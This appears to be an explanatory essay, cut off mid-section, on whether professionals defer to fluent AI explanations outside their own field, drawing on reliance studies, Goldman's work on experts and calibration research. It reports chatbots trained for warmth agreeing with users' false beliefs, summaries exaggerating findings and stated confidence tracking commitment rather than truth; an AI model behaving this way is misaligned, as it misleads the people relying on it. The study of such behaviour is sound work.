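# Whether experts defer to fluent AI explanations outside their own field

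## Deference, competence and how both are measured

Professionals often have to act on explanations that lie outside their training, as when a surgeon reads a radiologist's report or a judge listens to an engineer. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now also provide such explanations in almost any field, and their prose usually reads like a competent specialist's whether or not the content is right. Deference here means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, without judging its content for oneself. Researchers in medicine, human–computer interaction and philosophy have studied it using different terms and measures, so two studies of much the same behaviour can seem to contradict each other.

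A mathematician was recently in this position. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grows barely faster than n. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed δ > 0, the maximum is at least n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n. The question belongs to geometry, but the proof uses algebraic number theory. Its points come from an infinite tower of number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. In the blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, the mathematician set out to rework the argument with as little of that theory as possible, and disclosed that AI tools had helped with initial summaries and with explaining various fundamentals of algebraic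 number theory.

The proof is correct. But if one of those AI explanations had misstated the condition under which such a tower goes on forever, a number theorist who works with these towers would probably have noticed. A geometer could have followed every sentence and confirmed that the geometry follows from the number theory without being able to check the condition, except by looking it up.

### Three kinds of reader

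A specialist is someone trained and practised in the task at hand, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray. A non-task expert is a trained professional who specialises in something else, such as an internist reading the same X-ray. The term follows Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. A lay reader has no professional training that bears on the task. These labels depend on the task, so the internist is the specialist when the task is managing diabetes. Non-task experts also vary in how familiar they are with the task. Internists look at chest X-rays quite often, though with less training than radiologists, whereas a chemist may never have judged a proof in physics.

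Non-task experts are the hardest of these readers to predict. They know what a sound argument in a neighbouring field should look like, recognise much of the vocabulary, and can catch an arithmetical slip or a contradiction. They also have a long record of being right when an explanation struck them as right. In their own field, they know enough to notice if something is wrong. Outside it they lack that knowledge, but finding nothing to object to may feel much the same. This is so far only an argument, and one could also argue that professionals who have watched outsiders blunder in their field may be more careful in someone else's.

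Researchers have run few experiments on this group. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of those studies used lay users or crowd workers. Researchers therefore developed the measures described below largely on people who had no professional habits to mislead them.

### Deference, agreement, trust and reasoned acceptance

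Agreement is the easiest of these to observe. It is measured by adherence, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this measure does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who reached the same judgment themselves. Many experimenters therefore collect an answer before showing the advice. They can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, or the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. For example, a physician who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, reads an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 50% has moved half the way, a weight of 0.5.

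Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and it need not match behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, or may trust one highly mainly because its answers tend to agree with their own.

Reasoned acceptance is hard to tell from deference because both can end in a change of mind. Someone who defers would have accepted a wrong answer from the same source just as readily, whereas someone who had followed and tested the reasons would have objected to a faulty step. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two only by including some wrong answers.

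Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views of how users should treat the output of a reliable AI. On the "preemptionist" view, the output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. On the "total evidence" view, it joins them as one further reason, though often a heavy one. According to the track-record argument for replacement, if the AI is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's own judgment risks lowering accuracy. Lange objects that even a superior system can miss something the user knows, and that a user who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no grounds at all. Lange therefore proposes that users defer by default but hold back when the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or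 the user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Most of those conditions concern the source, and a reader can check them without understanding the explanation. An expert from another field may therefore have good reasons to defer without having a view on the content. Whether this policy of deferring is sensible depends on the system and the stakes.

A reader may defer to a bare recommendation, which is an AI's answer without reasons, or to a written explanation, which adds reasons in ordinary prose, whether or not they reflect how the AI reached the answer. Fluency is how easily the text reads, as distinct from how well it is organised, how confident it sounds and whether it is true. These qualities tend to occur together in the output of language models, so it is difficult to tell which of them a reader has responded to. An explanation may also contain off-subject reasoning,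 meaning steps that do not bear on the question, often borrowed from another field. Vocabulary is an unreliable way to identify such steps. The unit-distance proof, for example, depends on number fields, even though they look foreign in a problem about points in a plane.

### Four outcomes

Once the right answer is known, every encounter between a reader and an AI's answer falls into one of four cells.

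| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what the reader does, whatever the motive. Automation bias is a reader's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since a reader may also weigh the evidence honestly and still accept a wrong answer. Rejecting a wrong answer, the lower right-hand cell, guarantees the right one only when there are two possible answers. A physician who correctly rejects "melanoma" still has to name the disease.

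Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and it takes both rows of the table to measure it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow the method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate the share of wrong advice. Discrimination is then

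d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. General readiness to accept is a separate quantity, the response bias c, which equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. It is negative in people who tend to take advice and positive in people who tend to refuse it. A very trusting reader and a very suspicious one can have the same d′.

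### One hundred cases

If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reader working alone is right in 40, the reader can double their accuracy by accepting every answer the AI gives, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

A more critical reader might accept 90% of the AI's right answers and reject half of its wrong ones, which is respectable discrimination (a d′ of about 1.3). Accepting 90% of the 80 right answers gives 72. The reader also rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and replaces them with their own, which are right 40% of the time, adding 4. The total is 76, four fewer than the reader who accepts every answer.

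The general formula shows where the four cases went. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the reader accepts, r the share of wrong answers that the reader rejects, and q the reader's accuracy after a correct rejection. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r·q.

A reader who accepts every answer is right a proportion p of the time, so criticism improves accuracy only if (1 − p)·r·q is greater than p·(1 − a). The first quantity is the AI errors that the reader repairs, 4 in the example, and the second is the right answers that the reader rejects, 8 in the example. With the other numbers fixed, this reader would have to accept 95% of the right answers just to match the 80 obtained by accepting everything (76 + 4). Even a reader who caught all 20 wrong answers would do no better than that if they still accepted only 90% of the right ones (72 + 8).

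Specialist knowledge can raise q, the chance of giving the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. A specialist who accepts and rejects exactly as this reader does, but gives the right answer in eight of the ten cases after rejecting a wrong one, scores 80, and scores higher still if that knowledge also improves the decision to accept or reject. If a weaker AI gets only 60 of its 100 answers right, accepting everything yields 60, while the original critical reader scores 54 + 8 = 62. The track-record argument therefore holds only for some combinations of reader and system. It also depends on all errors being equally bad. In the first example, the critical reader makes 24 errors and the reader who accepts everything makes 20, but only 10 of the critical reader's errors come from accepting a wrong AI answer. If accepting a wrong answer leads to surgery and the other errors lead to a second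 test, the critical reader's 76 may be the better score.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 lay participants two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each participant answered four questions alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about each one and could revise their answers. The researchers chose questions so that the model's own answer was right in exactly three of every four. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, a large gain but still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always deferring to the model. They fell short even though they moved towards the model's answer about twice as far, in log-odds, when it was right as when it was wrong.

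Refusing good advice can do far more harm than this. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with 1,229 people, most of them lay, together with some physicians working inside their own field. When a person's first answer clashed with the AI's, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a marked bias towards refusal. If we apply them to the AI and the reader in the example, and assume that their errors are independent and that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, both are right in 32 cases, only the reader in 8, and only the AI in 48. The reader keeps the 32 shared right answers and 6.4 of the 8, and adopts 16.3 of the 48, which gives about 55 right answers, compared with 80 for accepting everything.

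Whether experts defer is therefore a separate question from whether they can tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. A group that defers a great deal may benefit from doing so, and may even do better than a more discerning group.

### Why the measures disagree

Trust questionnaires are the least informative of the common measures. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

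Adherence is a misleading measure of deference because it also depends on the reader's own accuracy. If a specialist and an AI are each right in 90% of cases, independently of each other, they will agree in at least 81% of cases even if the specialist never sees the AI's answer. A non-task expert who is right in 40% of cases would share only 36% of right answers with the same AI by chance, plus any errors they had in common. Adherence of 81% could therefore occur without any reliance on the AI in the specialist's case, but would suggest heavy reliance in the non-task expert's.

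Final accuracy depends on how good the AI is. If an experiment includes only correct advice, as the 2023 X-ray study did, anyone who accepts everything scores perfectly, so the results can show a benefit but not whether participants can tell good advice from bad. Mixing correct and incorrect advice helps, but average accuracy still doesn't show how often people accepted each kind. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians on questions in their own field. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the physicians saw an AI's answer with its cited sources. The researchers then looked only at cases where either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Physicians switched in 64.3% of the cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where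 it was wrong. If they had deferred indiscriminately, the first figure would have been high and the second near zero.

The second figure combines two very different rates. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its citations kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept it in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the support themselves, those already inclined to defer may have been more likely to find it. Still, reporting only the overall gain of twelve points would have hidden this difference.

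Low starting scores can also hide harm, because a score that starts near its minimum cannot fall much. This is called a floor effect. Suppose that on 100 cases where the AI is wrong, specialists working alone would get 80 right and non-task experts would get 10. After seeing the AI's wrong answers, the specialists get 60 right and the non-task experts get 2. The specialists' accuracy fell more, by 20 percentage points compared with 8. But the non-task experts lost four fifths of the right answers they would have given alone, while the specialists lost a quarter.

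Even that comparison leaves out the 90 cases that the non-task experts would have got wrong anyway. If they replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis in all 90, their accuracy would not change. Chanda and colleagues' measure of standing firm also excludes such cases, because it counts only readers who began with the right diagnosis. Only 48 of their 736 decisions by specialists qualified. Fewer would qualify among people who seldom begin right, so an experiment of ordinary size could miss the effect altogether. To detect over-reliance in non-task experts, researchers have to record which wrong answer people gave before and after seeing the AI's answer, as well as whether it was wrong.

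### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would have the same experts judge right and wrong explanations, of varying fluency, inside and outside their own field. For example, cardiologists and dermatologists could each judge explanations of cases from both fields. Specialists and experts from the other field would then read every explanation, and each expert's judgments in one field could be compared with their judgments in the other. This would rule out the difficulty of one field or the ability of one group as the cause of the result.

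For each case, the experimenters would prepare a right answer and a wrong one, then write an easy-to-read explanation and a clumsy one for each answer. Both versions would make the same claims in the same order, with about the same length and the same expressed confidence. No reader would see a case twice. Some right answers should come with faulty or irrelevant reasons, because accepting the answer does not show whether a reader noticed the flaw in the argument. Other readers would get a recommendation without an explanation, or no AI help, as a baseline for detecting a floor effect.

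Two design choices involve trade-offs. Making half the answers wrong gives the most statistical power, but it makes deference a hopeless strategy, which it often is not in practice. Recchia and colleagues kept the model right three times in four and told participants that it was right most of the time. Asking participants for an answer before they see the explanation shows whether they switch, which is why 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did it, but it may commit them to that first answer. Professionals who consult a chatbot about an unfamiliar problem often have no first answer, so half the participants should read the explanation before answering.

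Such a design would separate explanations that are often confounded in existing data. If d′ were lower outside readers' specialism regardless of how the answers were written, the cause would be missing knowledge. If the easy version made readers accept both right and wrong answers more often, they would be responding to the writing. If this happened only outside their specialism, experts would be deferring to fluency where they cannot judge the content. If the easy version made readers accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, fluency would be helping them follow the argument.

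## Why a fluent explanation seems to show that its author is right

Readers who trust a well-written explanation need not be lazy or gullible. They can give an argument for it, and most people act on something like this argument when they choose a doctor or a builder:

1. A reader who cannot check what an explanation claims has to judge it by outward signs.
2. Among people, easy command of a field's terms and arguments is hard to acquire without knowing the field.
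3. Fluency is therefore evidence of competence.
4. The AI writes fluently about the field.
5. Its explanation is therefore probably right.

The first three steps are reasonable, with exceptions. The last two are a problem because the second premise is about people, and nothing in the argument extends it to a system that learned to write in another way. The argument also uses "fluency" loosely, to cover ease of reading, good organisation, a confident manner and sometimes a friendly one. Each of these may relate differently to the truth.

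### What an outsider can judge

The standard treatment of the first premise is *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to hold against an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had described such a person's trust as blind. Goldman disagrees and lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

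Only the arguments are part of the explanation itself. Goldman calls a statement in an argument esoteric if the novice cannot establish its truth from personal knowledge, and exoteric if the novice may be able to. An argument can justify belief in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer notices how well an expert argues and infers that this expert knows more than the opponent, and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman's example is a debate in which one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other never manages a rebuttal. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the ability to produce them suggests that the expert knows more.

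Non-task experts can often check only part of an explanation themselves. A geometer reading about unit distances can have direct justification for the geometry but at best indirect justification for the number theory. If the geometry is right, the geometer may infer that the author was probably careful elsewhere too. That inference is fair when the author is human, since people seldom sign an argument they only half understand, but it needs separate evidence when the author is an AI.

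In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models improve results in two technical tasks and explain what they were doing. In compiler optimisation (making a program's machine code run faster), the models could observe little of what determined the result, and their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations identified the right mechanism. In choosing the settings for training a machine-learning system, the causes were easier to observe, and the explanations were right 30 points more often than the actions worked. The difference between the two tasks, 61 points, has a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 91, and two tasks are limited evidence. But the explanations were coherent in both, so a reader could not have told from their coherence whether the explanation or the action had failed.

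Goldman is wary of indirect justification when it depends on an expert's manner. Quick, smooth answers may mean that an expert has met the objections before, but skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts. Developers create a similar incentive when they train language models. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, notes that the later stages of training reward helpful and persuasive responses. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. A person who rates a model's answers can easily reward a lovely explanation without being able to assess whether it is likely.

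Goldman's debate also needs two sides, and a reader with one AI explanation has heard only one. Asking the same system for the opposing case may not help, because it may argue that case just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans from the general public discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants found the model more informative when it argued *for* the conspiracy. Arguing against the conspiracy did produce more of the large changes of mind, and the case for the conspiracy became far less persuasive when the researchers told the models to give only accurate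 information. Without that instruction, how well a model argued was poor evidence of which side was right.

### An actor before an audience of professionals

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested a version of the second premise in 1973. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) restates their hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture would leave experienced students feeling that they had learned something, even if the content was irrelevant, contradictory or empty. The researchers chose a professional actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, invented an impressive biography for him and introduced him as Dr. Fox. He spoke on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about.

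Armstrong (1980) describes a lecture made up of meaningless words, false logic, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. A total of 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators heard it in three sessions, each with an hour of lecture and half an hour of discussion. On a questionnaire afterwards, the audience called the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

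These listeners resemble non-task experts more closely than the participants in most later studies do, because they were trained professionals who were unfamiliar with mathematical game theory. But the experiment had no control group that heard the same actor give a sound lecture, or heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker without a biography. We therefore can't tell how much the delivery and the false credentials each contributed, or how kindly such audiences rate any visiting speaker.

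Ware later supplied some of the missing comparisons. He and Reed Williams showed 207 students lectures that varied separately in content and in the speaker's expressiveness, which they called "seduction". The students rated the lecture and then took a 26-item test. Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69* reprints the abstract. Students scored higher after lectures with more content and after expressive lectures. When the speaker was dull, their ratings reflected the amount of content, but when the speaker was expressive, they rated lectures with little content about as highly as those with a lot.

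In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Peer and Babad repeated the original study with the original video and new groups of students. They tested several other explanations for the favourable ratings, such as a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items, ignorance of the subject and the speaker's introduction as an authority. They also asked students directly what they had learned. The ratings were again favourable, but the students did not believe that the lecture had taught them much, even though they enjoyed it. Peer and Babad therefore rejected the original idea of "educational seduction". The 1973 questionnaire mainly measured approval of the speaker, and people can approve of a speaker without believing him.

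The second premise holds in a narrower form. An actor with a script can pass for an expert among outsiders for ninety minutes, but game theorists would soon have found him out. Most of the fluent specialists whom outsiders meet have already satisfied other specialists, who examined them, hired them and refereed their work. This screening is a large part of why fluency and knowledge go together in human experts. An AI's explanation usually reaches its reader without any specialist having looked at it.

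### How far fluency should move a reader

Evidence can be strong or weak, and the usual measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio. For fluency this is the probability of fluent prose if the answer is right, divided by the probability of fluent prose if the answer is wrong:

LR = P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong).

Suppose a human adviser is right about a certain kind of question 80% of the time, so the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If the adviser explains fluently in 80% of the cases where the answer is right and in 20% of the cases where it is wrong, a fluent explanation is four times as likely when the answer is right. The reader multiplies the prior odds by this ratio and gets 16 to 1, which raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to 94%.

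Suppose an AI is also right 80% of the time, but writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. The ratio is about 1.02, so fluency raises the probability that an answer is right only from 80% to about 80.3%. A reader who applies the human ratio to this AI will expect about 6 of every 100 fluent answers to be wrong, when about 20 are.

Making the right answers more fluent cannot fix this. The share of right answers that are fluent is at most 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong answers that are fluent. For a ratio of 4, at least three quarters of the AI's wrong answers would have to be noticeably clumsy. If 95% of them read well, the ratio is at most 1.05. Clumsy prose would be stronger evidence. In the example it occurs in 1% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, a ratio of one third, so seeing it should lower the probability that the answer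 is right from 80% to 57%. But readers would seldom see it, because only 14 answers in 1,000 are clumsy.

Wrong answers from current AI systems often read well. In an example from Eickhoff (2026), *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, a person with early-stage cancer asks which alternative clinics can treat it. The chatbot returns a polished answer with footnotes, but some of the claims are unfounded and the footnotes lead nowhere. If half the answers to a kind of question are wrong, the prior odds are even, and a reader who applies a likelihood ratio of 4 will be 80% sure of answers that are right half the time.

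Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes the broader objection that chatbots produce text without any check on whether it is true. That is too strong for today's systems. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and models have produced correct proofs, including the unit-distance proof. This success raises the prior odds that an answer is right, but it doesn't make fluent prose stronger evidence that it is. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reader should be 95% confident in its answers, and good prose shouldn't raise that figure if the model writes just as well when it is wrong.

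The argument's conclusion, that the AI's explanation is probably right, can therefore be true even though fluency does nothing to support it. This matters most for harder or more obscure questions, where the AI is less likely to be right but its prose may be just as fluent.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

Researchers have studied stated confidence by asking models to attach a number to each answer. Their results differ a great deal.

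Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, obtained the most favourable results. They put 100 trivia questions to models from two families. After they audited the questions for errors, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia, high confidence can therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures depend on very few cases. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask again for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of them. In 100 claims from biographies,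 the gap in confidence between supported and contradicted claims was modest.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify which answer came from a teenage author. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence correlated with correctness at only 0.12 over 324 judgments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, the correlation was negative, so they tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence stayed close to 88 out of 100 whatever the answer. Confidence differed much more between models than between right and wrong answers, so a reader who consulted two of them and believed the more confident one would mostly have been picking the model that usually states higher confidence.

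The difference between the tasks may explain some of this contrast. Trivia questions have settled answers, which may have appeared many times in a model's training data. A model guessing an author's age from a text has no such answer to draw on. Readers outside their own field often find it hard to tell which kind of question they have asked.

Stated confidence can be informative even when it is too high. If a model always overstated its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, a reader could subtract 20. The likelihood ratio depends on whether right and wrong answers come with different confidence figures, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference in general. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own rather than the user's. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026),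 average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, but the models tested answered only 16% to 29% of the ten-option questions correctly, far below the accuracy of today's leading systems.

Some experiments have looked for the cause inside the models. In an example from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly said that the politician Henry Feilden was an "architect". The researchers replaced this answer with the correct one and, separately, with "priest", which is wrong but plausible. Across such cases, the plausible wrong answers shifted the model's stated confidence about as much as the correct ones did, so its confidence depended on which answer was in the text and very little on whether that answer was true.

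*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probabilities that a model computes for its own words. Those probabilities, once calibrated, tracked correctness. When the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with these probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but its relation to correctness was near chance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models contain a usable signal of their own accuracy that generating text fails to bring out. Developers might therefore be able to make stated confidence more informative, but someone reading an ordinary chat reply currently sees only the text.

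Outsiders can tell where evidence is thin from the hedges scientists use, such as "in this study". Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts, in which six of the ten models systematically exaggerated. They often turned a cautious past-tense statement into a general present-tense one, so that "The treatment was effective in this study" became "The treatment is effective". Asking the chatbots for more accuracy made them exaggerate more often. Readers who took the confident wording of these summaries as a sign of strong evidence, as they might with a scientist's writing, would have been misled.

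Warmth can even count against an answer. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained chatbots to sound warmer. The warm versions made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The experiment covered more than 400,000 responses, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Suppose, for example, that a model errs in 10% of its answers and its warm version in 25%, and that readers see both equally often. Then 45% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones come from the warm version, so the likelihood ratio for warmth is about 0.64. The experiment compared different models, though, so it gives no reason to think that a particular chatbot is less accurate in its friendlier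 replies.

### Whether the other signs do better

If style is such weak evidence, readers might turn to the other signs on Goldman's list. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. The difficulty is more serious for some signs than for others.

Agreement between experts seems the most natural check, and Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show its limits. Suppose that a first expert, X, asserts a hypothesis H, and a second, Y, then agrees. The agreement multiplies the reader's odds by

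P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false).

If Y is a devoted follower of a guru, X, then Y is certain to accept whatever X asserts, true or false, so Y's agreement adds no support for X's claim H. The same is true if Y accepts only 40% of what X asserts, as long as Y is equally likely to accept the true claims and the false ones. Y's agreement counts only if Y was more likely to agree because H was true. That could happen if Y reached H by a separate route, or examined X's reasons and was ready to reject them.

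Asking one chatbot the same question several times is rather like polling the guru's followers. Meyer and colleagues generated three further answers to each trivia question. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. As with fluency, this limits how much agreement can show. Even if the extra answers had always agreed when the model was right, unanimity would have been only 2.25 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one in the first model, and 4 times as likely in the second. Models from different companies should be more independent, but they learn from much of the same text. Goldman similarly points out that experts in one field often depend on the same third expert without influencing each other directly.

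Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners certify candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental, so a certificate is no more reliable than the field that awards it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had abundant credentials but doubtful expertise. The nearest equivalent for an AI is its score on a professional examination. The score measures how often the AI answered that kind of question correctly, which may predict how it will do on similar questions but not how it will handle an unusual case.

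An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's errors. Goldman reports an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Knowing experts' interests is of little use when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole discipline shares a bias that outsiders cannot see. A language model has no career to protect, but its developer has a commercial reason to please users, and training a model to be agreeable can lead it to endorse false beliefs, as happened with the warm chatbots.

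Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can score experts' answers even in fields where they could not have judged those answers in advance, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. In the same way, a car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the car now runs. An expert who keeps picking the one remedy that works out of thousands is unlikely to be guessing. A practical objection is that novices may have no access to track records. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often two opposing witnesses have been right.

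AI users are better off than jurors here because they can put many questions to the same system and see whether the code runs or the machine starts. Experts using AI outside their field can also question it about their own specialism, where they know the answers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this direct calibration. But an internist who trusts an AI about skin lesions because she has found it reliable on diabetes is assuming that it is about as reliable in both areas, which questions about diabetes alone cannot establish.

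### How readers respond to fluent answers

Readers could give up the five-step argument once they saw how weak it was, but fluency also affects belief in a less deliberate way. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and they have found that people are more inclined to believe what they take in easily. Vidotto counts this "truth effect" among the reasons why AI prose convinces. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the statements true more often when they were easy to read, though nobody would defend the colour of the letters as evidence about Chile. A professional might likewise reject the five-step argument and still find a smooth explanation more believable.

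Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 experiment there in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The tie suggests either that eloquence made up for errors that users partly noticed, or that neither quality mattered much to them. If eloquence had raised the ratings and errors had not lowered them, the eloquent system would have scored higher. Curt answers are also short, so length may have affected the ratings too.

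*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied a chatbot's conversational tone. They told 477 online participants that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar link this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human intuition.

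All the advice in that experiment was false, so it did not test whether participants could tell good advice from bad. The same style might have increased belief in good advice just as much. Participants also had either no way to check the answer, a warning icon, an optional button for checking it or a button they had to press. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button pressed it, and they may already have been more sceptical than the rest.

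Other aspects of tone have mixed effects. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and either a polite or a neutral chatbot. Those with the polite chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers. Politeness is different from chattiness, and a polite assistant may sound less like an authority. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) varied stated uncertainty and human-like wording separately with 606 participants, and found that the effects on trust were more complicated than they had expected.

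| Experiment | Audience | What differed between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly | Professionals outside their field | Nothing (a single lecture combined confidence, humour and false credentials) |
| Ware and Williams | Students | Expressive delivery and amount of content, separately |
| Radboud University | Chatbot users | Fluency and probably length, together with accuracy |
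| Liao and Sundar | Online participants | Conversational tone, with false advice throughout |
| Pak and colleagues | Quiz participants | Politeness |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | 606 participants | Stated confidence and human-like wording, separately |

None of these experiments varied organisation, and none varied ease of reading while keeping the claims and length the same. The only audience of professionals outside their field heard a lecture that combined all the qualities.

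Even readers without training judge a fluent explanation partly by its content. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 lay participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than answers with a minor falsehood, and rated those as more accurate than answers with a major one. A warning about AI hallucinations lowered their ratings of both kinds of false answer but did not significantly change their ratings of genuine ones, so it helped them tell true answers from false ones.

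## Reasoning that strays from the subject, and who notices it

An explanation can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because one of them may be irrelevant to the conclusion. Checking the facts won't reveal this. The reader has to ask what the sentence contributes, which is hard to judge when it comes from an unfamiliar field. Dr. Fox's audience had this difficulty, but they also had to contend with a charming speaker and a false biography. Later researchers isolated the problem by adding irrelevant material to otherwise identical texts.

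### Deleting a step

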